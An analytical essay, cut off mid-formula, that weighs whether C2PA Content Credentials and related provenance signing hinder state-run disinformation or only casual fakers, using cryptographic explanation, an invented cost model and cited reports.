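# Does Provenance Signing Defend Against State Disinformation, or Only Against Low-Effort Fakes?

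## What a signature on a photo or video proves

Provenance signing means attaching to a photo, video or sound recording a digitally signed record of where it came from and how it has changed. The main scheme comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. C2PA publishes an open technical standard and calls the signed records Content Credentials. The first version of the standard came out in December 2021 and the current one, version 2.5, on 9 October 2026. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates support it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, notes that the European Commission named provenance as a key safeguard in its guidance on elections.

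Whether provenance signing works depends on who is doing the deceiving. Suppose a prankster uses an image generator to make a photo of a collapsed bridge and posts it to see how far it will spread. This is a low-effort fake, made with ordinary tools by someone with little at stake. Now suppose an intelligence service wants the same photo believed so that voters will blame a neighbouring country for the collapse. Its picture belongs to a state-level operation, a disinformation campaign that a government runs, pays for or directs, with staff, money and months to work. A defence that stops the prankster may barely slow the service. To judge which of them signing hinders, it helps to know exactly what a signature establishes, which is easiest to see with an honest photo.

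### One photo, from the camera to the reader

Suppose a bridge really collapses, and a news photographer arrives with a camera that supports the standard. Several companies sell such cameras, including Sony, whose *Camera Authenticity Solution* covered still images but not video as of December 2026.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera's software computes a hash of the image file. A hash is a number of fixed length that a public formula produces from the file's bytes. C2PA (2026), in version 2.3 of its specification, allows three such formulas, and even the shortest output is 256 bits long, which leaves room for about 10^77 different values. The same file always gives the same hash. If one pixel changes, the result is an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. The hash can therefore stand in for this exact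 file. (The record will sit inside the same file, so the formula skips the stretch of bytes that will hold it.)

The camera then writes statements about the photo, which C2PA calls assertions. These might include the camera model, the GPS location and a thumbnail. Two assertions are compulsory, according to C2PA's (2025) answers to common questions about the standard. One is the "hard binding", which contains the hash and so ties the record to the file. The other is a list of actions, in which the signer must state whether the file was newly created, such as a fresh photo or the output of an AI model, or was an existing file opened for editing.

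The software puts a reference to each of these assertions, along with its hash, into one short block called the claim. One assertion contains the photo's hash, and the claim contains that assertion's hash, so anything that protects the claim also protects the photo and all the assertions.

The protection comes from a digital signature. The camera holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the private key has a matching public key that anyone may have. Signing feeds the claim *c* and the private key into an algorithm and produces a signature:

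s = Sign(private key, c)

Anyone can later run a second algorithm, Verify(public key, c, s), which returns yes only if the claim c is unchanged and the signature s was made with the matching private key. Without that key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG.

A signature check can confirm that a particular key was used, but not whose key it was. The holder's name comes from a certificate, a small signed document in which a certificate authority, an organisation in the business of issuing certificates, declares that a public key belongs to a given holder. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate. C2PA calls the holder the signer, who is usually not the photographer. The authorities on C2PA's list issue certificates to hardware and software products, so the reader will tend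 to see the name of a camera maker or software company. The certificate also records a security level, which grades how well the product meets C2PA's security requirements.

Anyone can set up a certificate authority, so a checking tool needs a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. C2PA introduced an official trust list with version 2.0 of its standard in January 2024. Authorities now join the list through a conformance programme, which requires them to sign a legal agreement and follow C2PA's certificate policy.

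A manifest stops being valid when the camera's certificate expires, unless it contains a trusted timestamp. This is a statement, signed by an independent timestamping service, that this exact file and manifest existed at a given moment. A photographer with no network connection can add one later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. The timestamp establishes the latest time the photo could have been created, but the reader has to rely on the camera's own clock for the earliest.

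The other complication is that someone can steal a private key. The certificate authority can then revoke the certificate, announcing that no one should accept it any longer. A checking tool learns of the revocation by querying the authority over the internet or by reading an answer stored in the manifest. C2PA recommends storing that answer but does not require it.

When an editor at the newspaper's picture desk crops the photo and brightens the shadows, the file changes and the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard then adds a second manifest. The software checks the camera's manifest and records the outcome, names the original photo as the "parent", lists the edits, computes a new hash and signs the new manifest with a different key. The new manifest can also mark each edit as made by a person or an AI model, using the vocabulary in C2PA's *Use of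 Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (July 2026), a white paper that refers to version 2.4 of the standard. The camera's manifest stays in the file.

Only the last manifest in this chain, the "active" one, contains a hash that anyone can compare with the published picture, because the original file was not distributed with the cropped one. The camera's signature still verifies, but it covers only the camera's own statements. Readers have to trust whoever signed the second manifest that the published picture came from the camera's photo. If the camera included a thumbnail of the original, they can roughly compare the two by eye. C2PA acknowledges this dependence on the signer, and says that where part of a file's history is missing, people can still trust the file if they trust the signer of the active credential.

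### What the checking tool reports

A reader can check the published photo by opening it in a validator, a program or website that reads manifests. The validator finds the active manifest and checks the signature, the timestamp and any revocation information. It then checks the assertions and the earlier manifests. Finally, it recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

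C2PA describes a manifest that passes its checks as well-formed, valid or trusted. A *well-formed* manifest has the structure the standard requires, so software can read it. A *valid* manifest passes the cryptographic checks, which means the signature matches the claim, the assertions match their hashes, and the certificate was good at the time of signing. A *trusted* manifest is valid and also has a signer's certificate that leads back to an authority on the trust list. The validator also checks that the manifest belongs to the file, and if it does, C2PA calls the file "a valid asset".

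The step from valid to trusted matters most for deception. Anyone acting as their own certificate authority can make a well-formed, valid manifest in any name they like, but they cannot get it reported as trusted. A validator that showed readers only the word "valid" would therefore mislead them badly.

Whether a signature counts as "trusted" depends on which trust list the checking tool uses. As of mid-2026, no maker of dedicated cameras had a model in C2PA's conformance programme, and some makers run their own trust lists. A photographer's picture might pass on the camera maker's checking service but show as untrusted in a tool that accepts only C2PA's official list.

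### Provenance and truth

If the published photo passes every check, the reader knows that whoever controls the signing key signed these statements about this exact file, and that the file and the statements have not changed since. This makes it hard for a stranger to pass off a picture as a news agency's own. If someone reposts the bridge photo three years later as news from a different war, the timestamp will show that the photo is old.

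The signature does not prove that the statements are accurate or that the scene was what it appeared to be. The photographer could have pointed the camera at a film set, or the caption could blame a missile when the bridge fell from rust. If the caption is text on a web page, the signature does not cover it. If the newspaper put the caption into the manifest, the signature shows only who vouched for it.

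The standard's own backers agree that a valid signature does not prove that content is true. C2PA writes that Content Credentials make no judgement about whether provenance data is "true" and calls them "not a cure-all for misinformation". Under its specification's design principles, the standard should help people check that assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with, but should not rate them as good or bad. Young and colleagues write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true" and that how far to believe the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. Because these people have reason to want the scheme adopted, their statements are fairly strong evidence of its limits.

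Two details narrow the guarantee further. C2PA separates assertions that the signer made from those that the software "simply gathered" while building the manifest, so a signature on a statement doesn't necessarily mean the signer knew it was true. A file can also be signed at any time. Young and colleagues describe attaching a manifest to existing media, with whatever the signer chooses to state about its origin. A newspaper's signature on a photo therefore shows that the newspaper stood behind the file, but not, by itself, that one of its photographers took it.

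This limit applies to signing in general, not just to C2PA. In September 2026 Apple published the design of Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that works outside the C2PA scheme. It signs the data at the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture under Apple's signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers discussing the mode online asked what it would prove about a photograph of a screen.

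A prankster has no certificate that a validator will trust. An intelligence service might obtain one, or might have a friendly organisation that already holds one. If that organisation signed a false photo, a validator would correctly report the signature as trusted, because "trusted" describes the certificate.

### Pictures without a credential

All of this applies only when a photo or video has a manifest, and most have none. C2PA made the system opt-in, most existing pictures are older than the standard, and many new ones come from devices and programs that do not support it. Manifests are also easy to lose because they are data stored next to the picture, and the signature reveals changes to them but does not prevent deletion. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and social media platforms often discard manifests when people upload files.

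The reader can learn very little from a missing credential. A genuine photo of the bridge taken on an older phone looks the same to a validator as the prankster's fake. Young and colleagues also worry that people will start to dismiss genuine pictures because they lack a credential, and they want the industry to work on how tools display a missing credential.

People often confuse signing with two other techniques, watermarking and AI detection. Watermarking hides a signal in the pixels or sound, where it can survive some of the copying and compression that would destroy a manifest. AI detection software estimates from the content alone whether a model produced it.

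A watermark can hold an identification number that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest, so a validator can recover a credential after someone has removed it from the file. Young and colleagues recommend combining signing with watermarking where possible, especially for AI-generated media. They also compare the two with fingerprinting, which matches a picture against a database of known ones. They say that recovering lost manifests helps investigators when the adversary is unsophisticated or a hobbyist, but they expect even the best current versions of all three techniques to fail against advanced attackers such as nation states.

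## The case that signing stops only casual fakers

Many people who write about provenance signing, including some who want more of it, think it will deter the prankster with the bridge photo but do little to hinder an intelligence service.

This section uses two labels that are not established terms. A *cost barrier* makes an attack expensive enough to deter even an attacker with a great deal to gain. A *motivation gate* stops people who care little about succeeding, but not people who care a great deal. The same signature check could be a motivation gate if false signatures are cheap and a cost barrier if they are very expensive.

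### A lock on the front door

Some supporters of signing accept that it stops only casual fakers and are content with that. *Don't bring an AI detector to a deepfake fight*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this view. The essayist, who worked for years in image-generation research, expects software that tries to spot fakes to lose, because developers can train each new generator to get past the current detectors. Watermarks don't solve this, since they mark only the output of generators whose makers chose to add them. The essayist would rather distrust pictures by default and ask for proof that a real device captured a real scene.

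A signature from the camera is only part of that proof, because a certified camera can photograph a screen. The essayist therefore proposes that phones also sign readings from their other sensors, such as the depth sensor, microphone, motion sensor and GPS receiver. Software could then check that the readings agree, for example that the movement in a video matches the movement the phone recorded and that the sound suits the size of the room. A faker would have to make all the readings agree, so the essayist expects each new sensor to multiply the difficulty of faking. That is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements to support it.

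Even so, the essayist concedes that a state might build equipment that fools every sensor at once, and calls this "an acceptable risk", comparing the defence to a front-door lock. A determined burglar with the right tools will get past a lock, but people still fit them because most burglars won't go to that much trouble. The essayist's realistic threat is "not nation-states" but people such as someone with a grudge who fakes a video of a former partner, or someone who wants to discredit a witness in a civil case. Such fakes can do terrible harm to the people in them, and a defence against them would be worth having even if it did nothing to hinder governments.

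The essayist's list of people he or she expects signing to stop includes political operatives who produce low-effort propaganda in bulk. They fit badly on that list because they may well work for a government. Whether signing stops them depends on how many fakes they can post under one false signature, which the door-lock comparison does not cover.

The reasoning is older than C2PA. Hany Farid, a specialist in exposing doctored images, told New Zealand's public broadcaster (RNZ, 2019) that forensic techniques take fakery "out of the hands of the average person" without ending it. Experts and film studios would still be able to make convincing fakes, but he thought that a manageable risk compared with millions of people doing it. Farid was talking about detection, at a time when a good fake still took skill. Image generators have since removed most of the need for skill, so the barrier to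 casual fakers would now have to be the difficulty of getting a signature.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke takes much the same position in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, a blog post from mid-2026. He accepts that skilled users will misuse private keys, because the keys have to sit in people's own cameras, phones and editing software. He still expects C2PA to hold back much AI-made material in the long run, once nearly every picture is signed, because most users are not that skilled.

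He needs that condition because the door-lock comparison is imperfect: a burglar has to get past the lock to steal anything, but a faker can post a picture without a signature.

### The faker's easier goal

The intelligence service might like voters to believe that a news agency took its bridge photo, but it often doesn't need them to. The photo can keep circulating without a signature as long as nobody shows that it is fake.

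Marking fakes does little to prevent state disinformation. Many companies that run image generators now sign or watermark what their systems produce, which helps when the user has no wish to deceive. To expose a deceiver, nearly every generator would have to add a mark, and the mark would have to be very hard to remove. A government trying to swing an election will not label its own fakes, and it can use its own computers to run a generator that adds no mark.

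Marking genuine pictures is the more promising idea because it doesn't need the deceiver's cooperation. But it exposes a fake only if people expect genuine pictures to have credentials. *C2PA is just a stalking horse for DRM* (2023), an opinion piece on Martin Thomson's blog Low Entropy, makes this its main objection to C2PA as a defence against misinformation. It argues that anyone spreading falsehoods can avoid the credentials or strip them out, and "because having no metadata is normal", nobody will notice.

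Missing credentials are normal now. Goedecke cites figures from FotoForensics, a website where people upload pictures for analysis. It receives about a dozen signed pictures a week, or roughly 600 out of 900,000 a year, and almost all of them come from AI generators. People who use a forensics site may not be typical, but the true share would have to be 750 times higher for half of all pictures to have credentials. If AI pictures have credentials and camera photos mostly don't, someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photo only has to remove its credential. For this reason Goedecke thinks it is pointless to sign only AI images, and the marking rules in the EU's AI Act require no more than that.

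Other writers value signing but agree about its limit. *Beyond Watermarks*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says C2PA has many valuable uses but "is not intended to solve the problem of online disinformation, and it won't". *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes four situations in which it expects provenance not to help, and only one of them, an attacker compromising the device that takes the picture, requires real work from a state. The paper still recommends signing official announcements, election information and widely seen news, because a credential can raise confidence in those items even if everything else online stays doubtful.

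The easier goal would disappear if unsigned pictures became rare enough to arouse suspicion. Goedecke thinks that is achievable, but every camera and phone maker would have to sign pictures by default, and every social media company would have to keep the manifests, which add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. He expects this to take many years and probably more regulation.

The Low Entropy piece sees much greater drawbacks to universal signing. Editing software can make trustworthy signatures only if it hides its signing key from the person using it, who could otherwise sign false statements in the software company's name. Digital rights management (DRM), the technology behind copy protection, also works by hiding things from a computer's owner. The piece therefore predicts that universal signing would require either locked-down software or editing in the cloud. It judges that this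 isn't worthwhile, since very little independent research has examined whether provenance reduces misinformation.

Both writers think signing would be more likely to work against misinformation if nearly everything had a credential. They say less about how the effect would differ between a prankster and a state, but a small calculation can show the difference.

### A model with invented numbers

Every figure in this model is invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

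Let a fake be worth V dollars to its maker if the public believes it. The public believes it with probability s if it has a false signature that validators report as trusted, and with probability u if it has no signature. Getting the false signature costs C dollars, and making the picture costs nothing.

An unsigned fake is then worth uV on average, and a signed one is worth sV − C. Buying the signature pays when the second amount is larger, which means when

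(s − u)V > C

The left side is the extra chance of being believed, multiplied by what belief is worth.

Suppose s = 0.5, C = $50,000, and V is $500 for the prankster (a rough price for an evening's attention) and $5,000,000 for the state.

If the public hardly cares about credentials, so that u = 0.495, a signature adds half a percentage point to the chance of belief. That is worth $2.50 to the prankster and $25,000 to the state, so neither will pay $50,000 for a signature. Both post unsigned fakes, and signing hinders neither of them. The Low Entropy piece describes this situation.

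If the public heavily distrusts unsigned pictures, so that u = 0.05, the signature is worth $225 to the prankster, who still can't justify buying one. The unsigned fake is now worth only $25, so a prankster who values the evening's work at $50 no longer has reason to make it. The signature is worth $2,250,000 to the state, so the state buys one. This is the outcome the LessWrong essayist hopes for, in which the casual faker stops and the state continues.

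Finally, if the distrust remains and C rises to $3,000,000, the signature costs more than the $2,250,000 it would bring in, so the state stops buying too. It can still post an unsigned fake, but few people will believe it.

| Invented case | Worth of a signature to the prankster | Worth of a signature to the state | Who buys one | Prankster's fake brings in | State's fake brings in, after costs |
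|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.495, C = $50,000 | $2.50 | $25,000 | Nobody | $247.50 | $2,475,000 |
| u = 0.05, C = $50,000 | $225 | $2,250,000 | The state | $25 | $2,450,000 |
| u = 0.05, C = $3,000,000 | $225 | $2,250,000 | Nobody | $25 | $250,000 |

The last two columns contain the best argument for the motivation-gate view. When the public turns against unsigned pictures and C stays at $50,000, the prankster loses 90% of the fake's value and the state loses 1%. The state can choose between an unsigned fake worth uV and a signed one worth sV − C. Because it can always switch to the signed fake, distrust of unsigned pictures can never cost it more than C, which here is $50,000 out of a possible $2,500,000. Switching wouldn't help the prankster, because the signature costs a hundred times more than the fake could bring in.

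The state also doesn't need to wait for strong distrust before it buys a false signature. The signature is worth its cost if it raises the chance of belief by more than C/V, which is one percentage point, so it is enough for the public to care slightly about signing.

The model leaves out some things that would help the defenders, such as the harm to the state if exposure of a false signature embarrassed it or led investigators to it. That harm would belong in C. The model also assumes that a fake is useful only if people believe it, but a state may be satisfied with a picture that merely spreads confusion. In that case u and s both matter less, and so does signing.

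### How rare unsigned pictures would have to be

The model's result depends mostly on the fall in u from 0.495 to 0.05. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) helps explain what could cause that fall. It calculates the probability that a political recording is genuine when it has no credential and a detector has not flagged it.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic and 700 are genuine. The detector catches 90% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. If nobody signs anything, 665 genuine recordings and 30 synthetic ones pass the detector, so an unsigned recording that passes is genuine about 96% of the time.

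If 90% of the genuine recordings have credentials, only 70 genuine ones are still unsigned. About 66 of those pass the detector, along with the same 30 synthetic ones. The credibility of an unsigned recording that passes drops to 69%, because there are far fewer unsigned genuine recordings but just as many fakes. The book treats this drop as intended, since it gives honest people a reason to sign.

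We can put these percentages into the invented model if we treat a signed recording as fully credible and an unsigned one as believed in proportion. With s still at 0.5, 90% coverage gives u of about 0.345. The signature is worth around $775,000 to the state, far more than its $50,000 cost, so the state buys one. The prankster's unsigned fake still earns about $172, well above the $50 cost of an evening's work. The prankster gives up only when u falls below 0.1, which takes roughly 99% coverage in the book's formula. Lowering u to 0.05 takes about 99.5%.

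These numbers are a problem for the contented version of the argument. From modest coverage to almost complete coverage, a state already finds false signatures worth buying, while a prankster can still do without one. Signing would shut out casual fakers only once coverage was almost complete. A prankster who cared less about the result would give up sooner, as would one who had to get past platforms that hide or label unsigned pictures. The LessWrong essayist asks for such platform policies, along with legal penalties for presenting untagged content as factual evidence, and does not expect signing to work without them.

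The formula also favours signing by assuming that nobody can forge a credential, which is the very thing a state would try to do. It also assumes that viewers think a picture is less likely to be genuine when its credential is missing, but the book itself cites research suggesting that voters mostly do not update in this way. Young and colleagues worry that people will come to dismiss unsigned pictures, but this is still only a forecast. If viewers ignore missing credentials, u stays close to s at any level of coverage, and signing does not stop even the prankster. Only studies of real viewers can show whether they discount unsigned pictures.

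### What would stop a state as well

Signing is a cost barrier to governments only if a false signature costs more than it is worth to them. In the model, once the public distrusts unsigned pictures, that threshold is $2,250,000 for a single fake.

A state may not need to pay for every fake, though. If it controls a signing key, it can sign many files, and the condition becomes

n(s − u)V > C

where n is the number of fakes it can sign before the key stops being useful. Even at C = $3,000,000, the state comes out ahead if the key lasts for two fakes instead of one. The same formula covers the political operative who makes propaganda in bulk. If each item is worth only $500, as with the prankster, a $50,000 signature pays for itself on the 223rd item. Signing would stop this operative only if the signature failed before then.

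Revoking the certificate is supposed to make a signed fake fail, but it has to happen quickly, because a fake has much of its effect in the first hours or days. Suppose revocation takes away all the extra belief that the state has not yet won. With one fake and a false signature that costs C = $50,000, the authority would have to act before the state had won about 2% of that extra belief, which is hardly realistic. If C were $1,000,000, it could act at any point before the state had won about 44%. So a false signature doesn't have to cost millions if revocation is quick, but revocation alone can't make up for a cheap one.

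Revocation also works only if validators check for it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that some conforming validators still accept revoked certificates, so a false signature may pass as valid even after it has been discovered and its certificate revoked.

The amount C depends on how hard it is in practice to make a certified camera sign a false picture, steal a key, or find an organisation with a trusted certificate that is willing to sign the picture, so it cannot be determined from the C2PA standard. For a state that already controls such an organisation, C might be close to zero.

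## The case that signing also makes state disinformation harder

A state that controls a friendly organisation can easily get it to sign a false photo of a collapsed bridge, but it can't get the BBC's signature without the BBC's key. People who defend signing as a barrier to states mostly rely on this difference. They claim that signing lets a named institution prove what it published, which makes the institution harder to impersonate. They don't claim that it catches fakes. The BBC published its first article with Content Credentials in March 2024. It summed up the aim in the title of its launch post, *Mark the good stuff*, which appears in The Living Library.

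### Posing as a broadcaster

Suppose the intelligence service makes a false video of the bridge and adds a broadcaster's logo. It can't add the broadcaster's signature without the private key, although anyone can delete the signature from one of the broadcaster's real videos. Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025), in *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, conclude that "No adversary can impersonate a publisher". They work for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters whose members are obvious targets for such a video. Young and colleagues agree that the signer "can't technically be forged". Their expectation that states will defeat signing is consistent with this, because a state can remove a signature, or obtain one in another name, without breaking the cryptography.

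Government cyber agencies take a similar view. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and the UK advised organisations to prepare for Content Credentials. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) says that when people consistently sign their media, it becomes harder for anyone to claim credibly that a fake image of them is real. The agencies recommend keeping metadata intact, adding watermarks and fingerprints, and telling the public about the signing. They also say that Content Credentials can't solve the problem without detection, education and new laws.

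In Cooper's *Beyond deepfakes*, an interview for the UK computing institute BCS, Adobe researcher John Collomosse applies the same reasoning to politicians, celebrities and news organisations. He says France Télévisions already signs its daily news output.

This reasoning avoids part of the problem in the previous section, that unsigned pictures become suspicious only once nearly everyone signs. To expose the fake broadcaster video, only the broadcaster has to sign nearly everything it publishes, though its credentials also have to survive until viewers see them.

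Let *a* be the share of its videos that the broadcaster signs, and *b* the share of copies that still have a credential when they reach a viewer. A genuine copy lacks a credential with probability 1 − ab, while the fake always lacks one. A missing credential therefore multiplies the odds that the video is fake by

1 / (1 − ab)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer thinks a video with the broadcaster's logo is equally likely to be fake or genuine, and that the broadcaster signs 99% of its output. If 5% of copies keep their credentials, the multiplier is about 1.05, and a missing credential raises the viewer's estimate that the video is fake from 50% to 51%. If 95% of copies keep them, the multiplier is about 17 and the estimate rises to 94%. Watermarks that lead back to a lost manifest would help by raising *b*.

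The viewer must also know that the broadcaster signs its videos and think to check. Hoffmann and colleagues report a BBC trial with about 1,200 self-selected users, in which 83% said they trusted content more after seeing its credentials. That gives broadcasters a reason to sign, but it doesn't show that the same people would notice a missing credential.

Even a viewer who checks may not see the broadcaster's name. The certificates on C2PA's official list mostly name products, and according to C2PA, the core specification doesn't directly address the identity of people or organisations, though optional extensions do. The press-standards body IPTC hosts the news industry's own list of verified publishers. Christian Paquin, who co-wrote the Microsoft report, describes building a browser extension that used this list to verify a BBC video (Paquin 2024, *C2PA browser extension validator*). According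 to Hoffmann and colleagues, as of July 2025 C2PA's official checking site did not show the metadata that news publishers add, and IPTC was developing a separate tool for that metadata.

A forger can exploit this confusion about names. In *Where are you from?*, Paquin (2025) accepts that attackers can't cryptographically impersonate someone else, but warns that the attackers' own credentials could still mislead people, as look-alike web addresses do. The EBU's claim therefore holds for a particular key, but a hurried reader may still mistake one name for another.

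A propaganda outlet can also sign under its own name. *Countering AI disinformation and deep fakes with digital signatures*, a forum post, proposes signing as a defence against CopyCop, a network of websites that used language models to rewrite real news stories. One commenter asked what would stop CopyCop from calling itself a trusted news source and signing its own images. The poster replied that nothing would, but readers would probably give more weight to an article they knew came from a reputable outlet than to one they knew came from a propagandist. That is a fair answer for readers who already know which sources are reputable, but it does little for a reader who has never heard of either outlet.

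### Showing that a video was never published

A signature can only prove that the broadcaster published something. To prove that the bridge video isn't its own, the broadcaster needs a complete record of its output that doesn't include the video.

*AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) describes a forerunner of C2PA that included such a record. In this system, designed by Microsoft researchers, publishers would register every signed manifest on a public ledger, a shared list designed so that nobody could secretly alter past entries. A separate database would let a video player find the manifest even if the file had lost it. If a video had no entry, the publisher had never registered it, though a dishonest publisher could leave out a real video and then disown it. C2PA is compatible with such ledgers but does not rely on them, citing their complexity, environmental impact and difficulty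 of scaling, so each institution has to decide what record to keep. The NSA and its partners advise keeping the original media in secure, preferably read-only, storage, so that staff can look up a copy that has lost its credential.

*Public content provenance for organizations*, a December 2025 paper by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a provenance record to a notary's register. Communications staff and fact-checkers could use the record to confirm or refute claims about what an organisation published. This seems more realistic than expecting every viewer to check, because one fact-checker can inform many people.

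However, a broadcaster can already issue a statement that a video isn't its own. A record adds something only if outsiders believe that the broadcaster didn't write it afterwards. The Canadian and UK guidance says that organisations are unlikely to gain much trust by signing their own provenance records, and suggests third-party operators or auditors. It also warns that during a short event such as an election, checking the record may take longer than the event lasts, and that other ways of building trust may bring a better return. It suggests considering partial or trial versions. Ollie Whitehouse, the UK centre's chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Agencies Push for Digital Trust Amid AI Era* that there is "no single solution" for trust in digital content.

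In March 2024 the BBC signed a video of people fleeing through a cemetery in Port-au-Prince, Haiti, and put its fact-check inside the credential. The fact-check, which Hoffmann and colleagues reproduce, includes a correction from 28 March. The BBC had learned that most of the gunfire in the original video came from an older, unrelated recording, and had muted it. Because the fact-check is signed, nobody can quietly change it. But signing could not protect the BBC from a social media user who had edited the sound before the BBC found the video.

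### What a stolen key is worth

A state might steal the broadcaster's key. According to the forum post, the owner can then revoke the key and replace it, although people can no longer trust signatures made with the old one. On this view, a theft exposes one signer for a limited time, so the state can sign fewer fakes.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how the signer organises its keys. England and colleagues would give a media organisation one parent certificate, which it could use to issue separate certificates to its departments and staff. A thief would then gain less from a single correspondent's key than from the organisation's. If a software company signed every customer's work with the same key, a theft would expose far more.

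A state that steals a signing key can keep using it until someone notices the theft. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a stolen certificate to pass off an AI-generated image as a camera photo. A careful validator can flag the image if someone has discovered and reported the theft. Otherwise, even a validator that is working as intended may show the false record to the public. A broadcaster would probably notice soon if a prominent video it never made appeared under its signature. But a single false report in the last days of an election campaign could do its damage before then, and a fake signed with a major broadcaster's key would be worth more to the state than one signed with an obscure company's.

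Revocation also needs a cut-off date. A trusted timestamp shows that a signature is older than the revocation, so the broadcaster doesn't have to lose its whole archive, the loss feared in the forum post. But if nobody knows when the theft happened, the authority has to guess. A cut-off that is too late leaves some false signatures valid, and one that is too early causes genuine reports to be rejected. This assumes validators check for revocation, which some do not.

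The argument also assumes that the state wants people to believe the fake. If it wants them to doubt the broadcaster instead, it might welcome the discovery of the theft, because that would cast suspicion on every recent report.

### Following a false signature

A signed fake contains a certificate that an authority issued to somebody, ideally after checking who they were, whereas an unsigned fake may contain no clue to its maker. The same certificate appears on every file its key signs, so one exposed fake can help investigators find others.

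The idea is older than C2PA. In *The Danger of Deepfakes* (2018), an article on the national security site Lawfare, the cybersecurity scholar Herb Lin proposed that manufacturers sell cameras and sound recorders that sign everything they record. A public database would link each device's key to its buyer, so any signed recording could be traced to a particular purchaser. Nobody would have to buy one, but news organisations and others who wanted to prove they had recorded something would have a reason to.

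Lin recognized that someone could obtain a registered device and tamper with its electronics to make it sign a false recording. The signature would then identify the registered owner, who might only be a victim of theft. A Russian company had already cracked the signing systems in Canon and Nikon cameras. Lin also doubted that people would care about the source of a video that stirred strong emotions in them.

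C2PA has no equivalent of Lin's database, and it leaves personal identity out of its core specification to protect privacy. If a camera or editing program signed the file, the trail may therefore end at the company that made the product. Investigators would then need that company's help, and it might not know who used the product. A front company that obtained its own certificate would leave a better trail, because the certificate authority would have a record of the application.

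Being traced deters a state only if exposure harms it. In the model from the previous section, a false signature cost the state $50,000 and was worth $2,250,000 once the public distrusted unsigned pictures. The expected harm from exposure would have to exceed $2,200,000 per fake before the state stopped buying signatures. A government that has denied many such campaigns may not expect to lose that much. In broader work on deterrence at Microsoft, Young and colleagues considered 14 kinds of risk, including disinformation, and expected signing, watermarking and fingerprinting each to do little to reduce the harm from some of them.

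### The comparison with secure websites

Supporters often compare signing with HTTPS, which secure websites use to prove to a browser, with a certificate, that it has reached the real owner of the web address. Many sites did without HTTPS until browsers began to warn people about them. Google's Chrome has marked all pages without it "Not secure" since 2018. Paquin predicted in 2024 that signed media would become standard in the same way, and that content without certified provenance would eventually "look very suspicious".

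The comparison with HTTPS holds for the technology. C2PA uses the same kind of certificate, and England and colleagues expected the certificate authorities that serve websites to check the identity of media organisations too. The comparison also holds for impersonation, since HTTPS stops a fraudster from using a bank's exact address but not from registering a similar one.

Warnings about missing protection work less well for photos than for websites. A website's owner can install a missing certificate, but a newspaper can't stop other companies from discarding the manifest when people share its photo. A warning on every unsigned picture would therefore hurt many honest publishers. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not intend to create a two-tier system. The NSA and its partners say that a missing credential should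 not automatically make media less trustworthy, since people may withhold information for privacy or lack the technology. But they expect that the public may come to suspect unsigned media if signing becomes widespread.

Unsigned pictures have no equivalent of the "Not secure" label yet. Collomosse says Google has announced plans to bring C2PA into search and browsers, but showing a credential when one exists is much easier than warning people when one is missing.

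Young and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of a browser warning. They suggest that tools show the public a result only when there is high confidence that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged, and leave weaker evidence to forensic investigators. They examined 60 combinations of results that a tool might get from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint, assuming that a secure online service had made and signed the file. Twenty of these gave high confidence. In each, either the file had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. Displaying weak signals can mislead people, for example by labelling a genuine photo as AI-made because of a trivial AI edit.

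If tools follow this advice, someone who checks the false broadcaster video will see no provenance information, as they would for most genuine videos today. Young and colleagues say that if the public grows more sceptical of unsigned media, it may also make sense for tools to tell people when provenance "cannot be asserted". That message would be the closest thing to a browser's warning, but it would help the broadcaster only if its genuine videos kept their credentials. Otherwise, people would see the same message on those too.

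## The case that signing could help hostile governments

Suppose the bridge really has collapsed from rust, and the government that neglected it blames a neighbouring country. A resident has a video of the rusted cables. If the video has no credential, officials can call it a fake. If it has one, the credential may help the police find the resident. Critics worry about both outcomes, and some conclude that signing could do more harm than good.

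Much of the material for this case comes from C2PA itself. C2PA (2024) assessed how its standard could hurt people, and rated each potential harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and effect on vulnerable groups. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, count 38 harms in the assessment. Both work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence. WITNESS joined C2PA at the start, co-chairs its Threats and Harms Task Force and led the assessment. The ratings are judgements by people who know the system well, not measurements of harm that has already happened.

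### Misplaced confidence

A trust mark is meant to make people believe marked pictures more, but the earlier model with invented numbers assumed that people believe a signed fake half the time, about as often as they believed any picture before signing. If the mark works and the chance that people believe a signed picture rises to 0.9, while a false signature still costs $50,000, the state's signed fake is worth 0.9 × $5,000,000 − $50,000, or $4,450,000. Its unsigned fake was worth $2,475,000 when nobody cared about credentials, so signing has made the state almost $2,000,000 better off.

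Let u₀ be the chance that people believed an ordinary picture before signing became common. The state gains from signing when

sV − C > u₀V, which means s − u₀ > C/V

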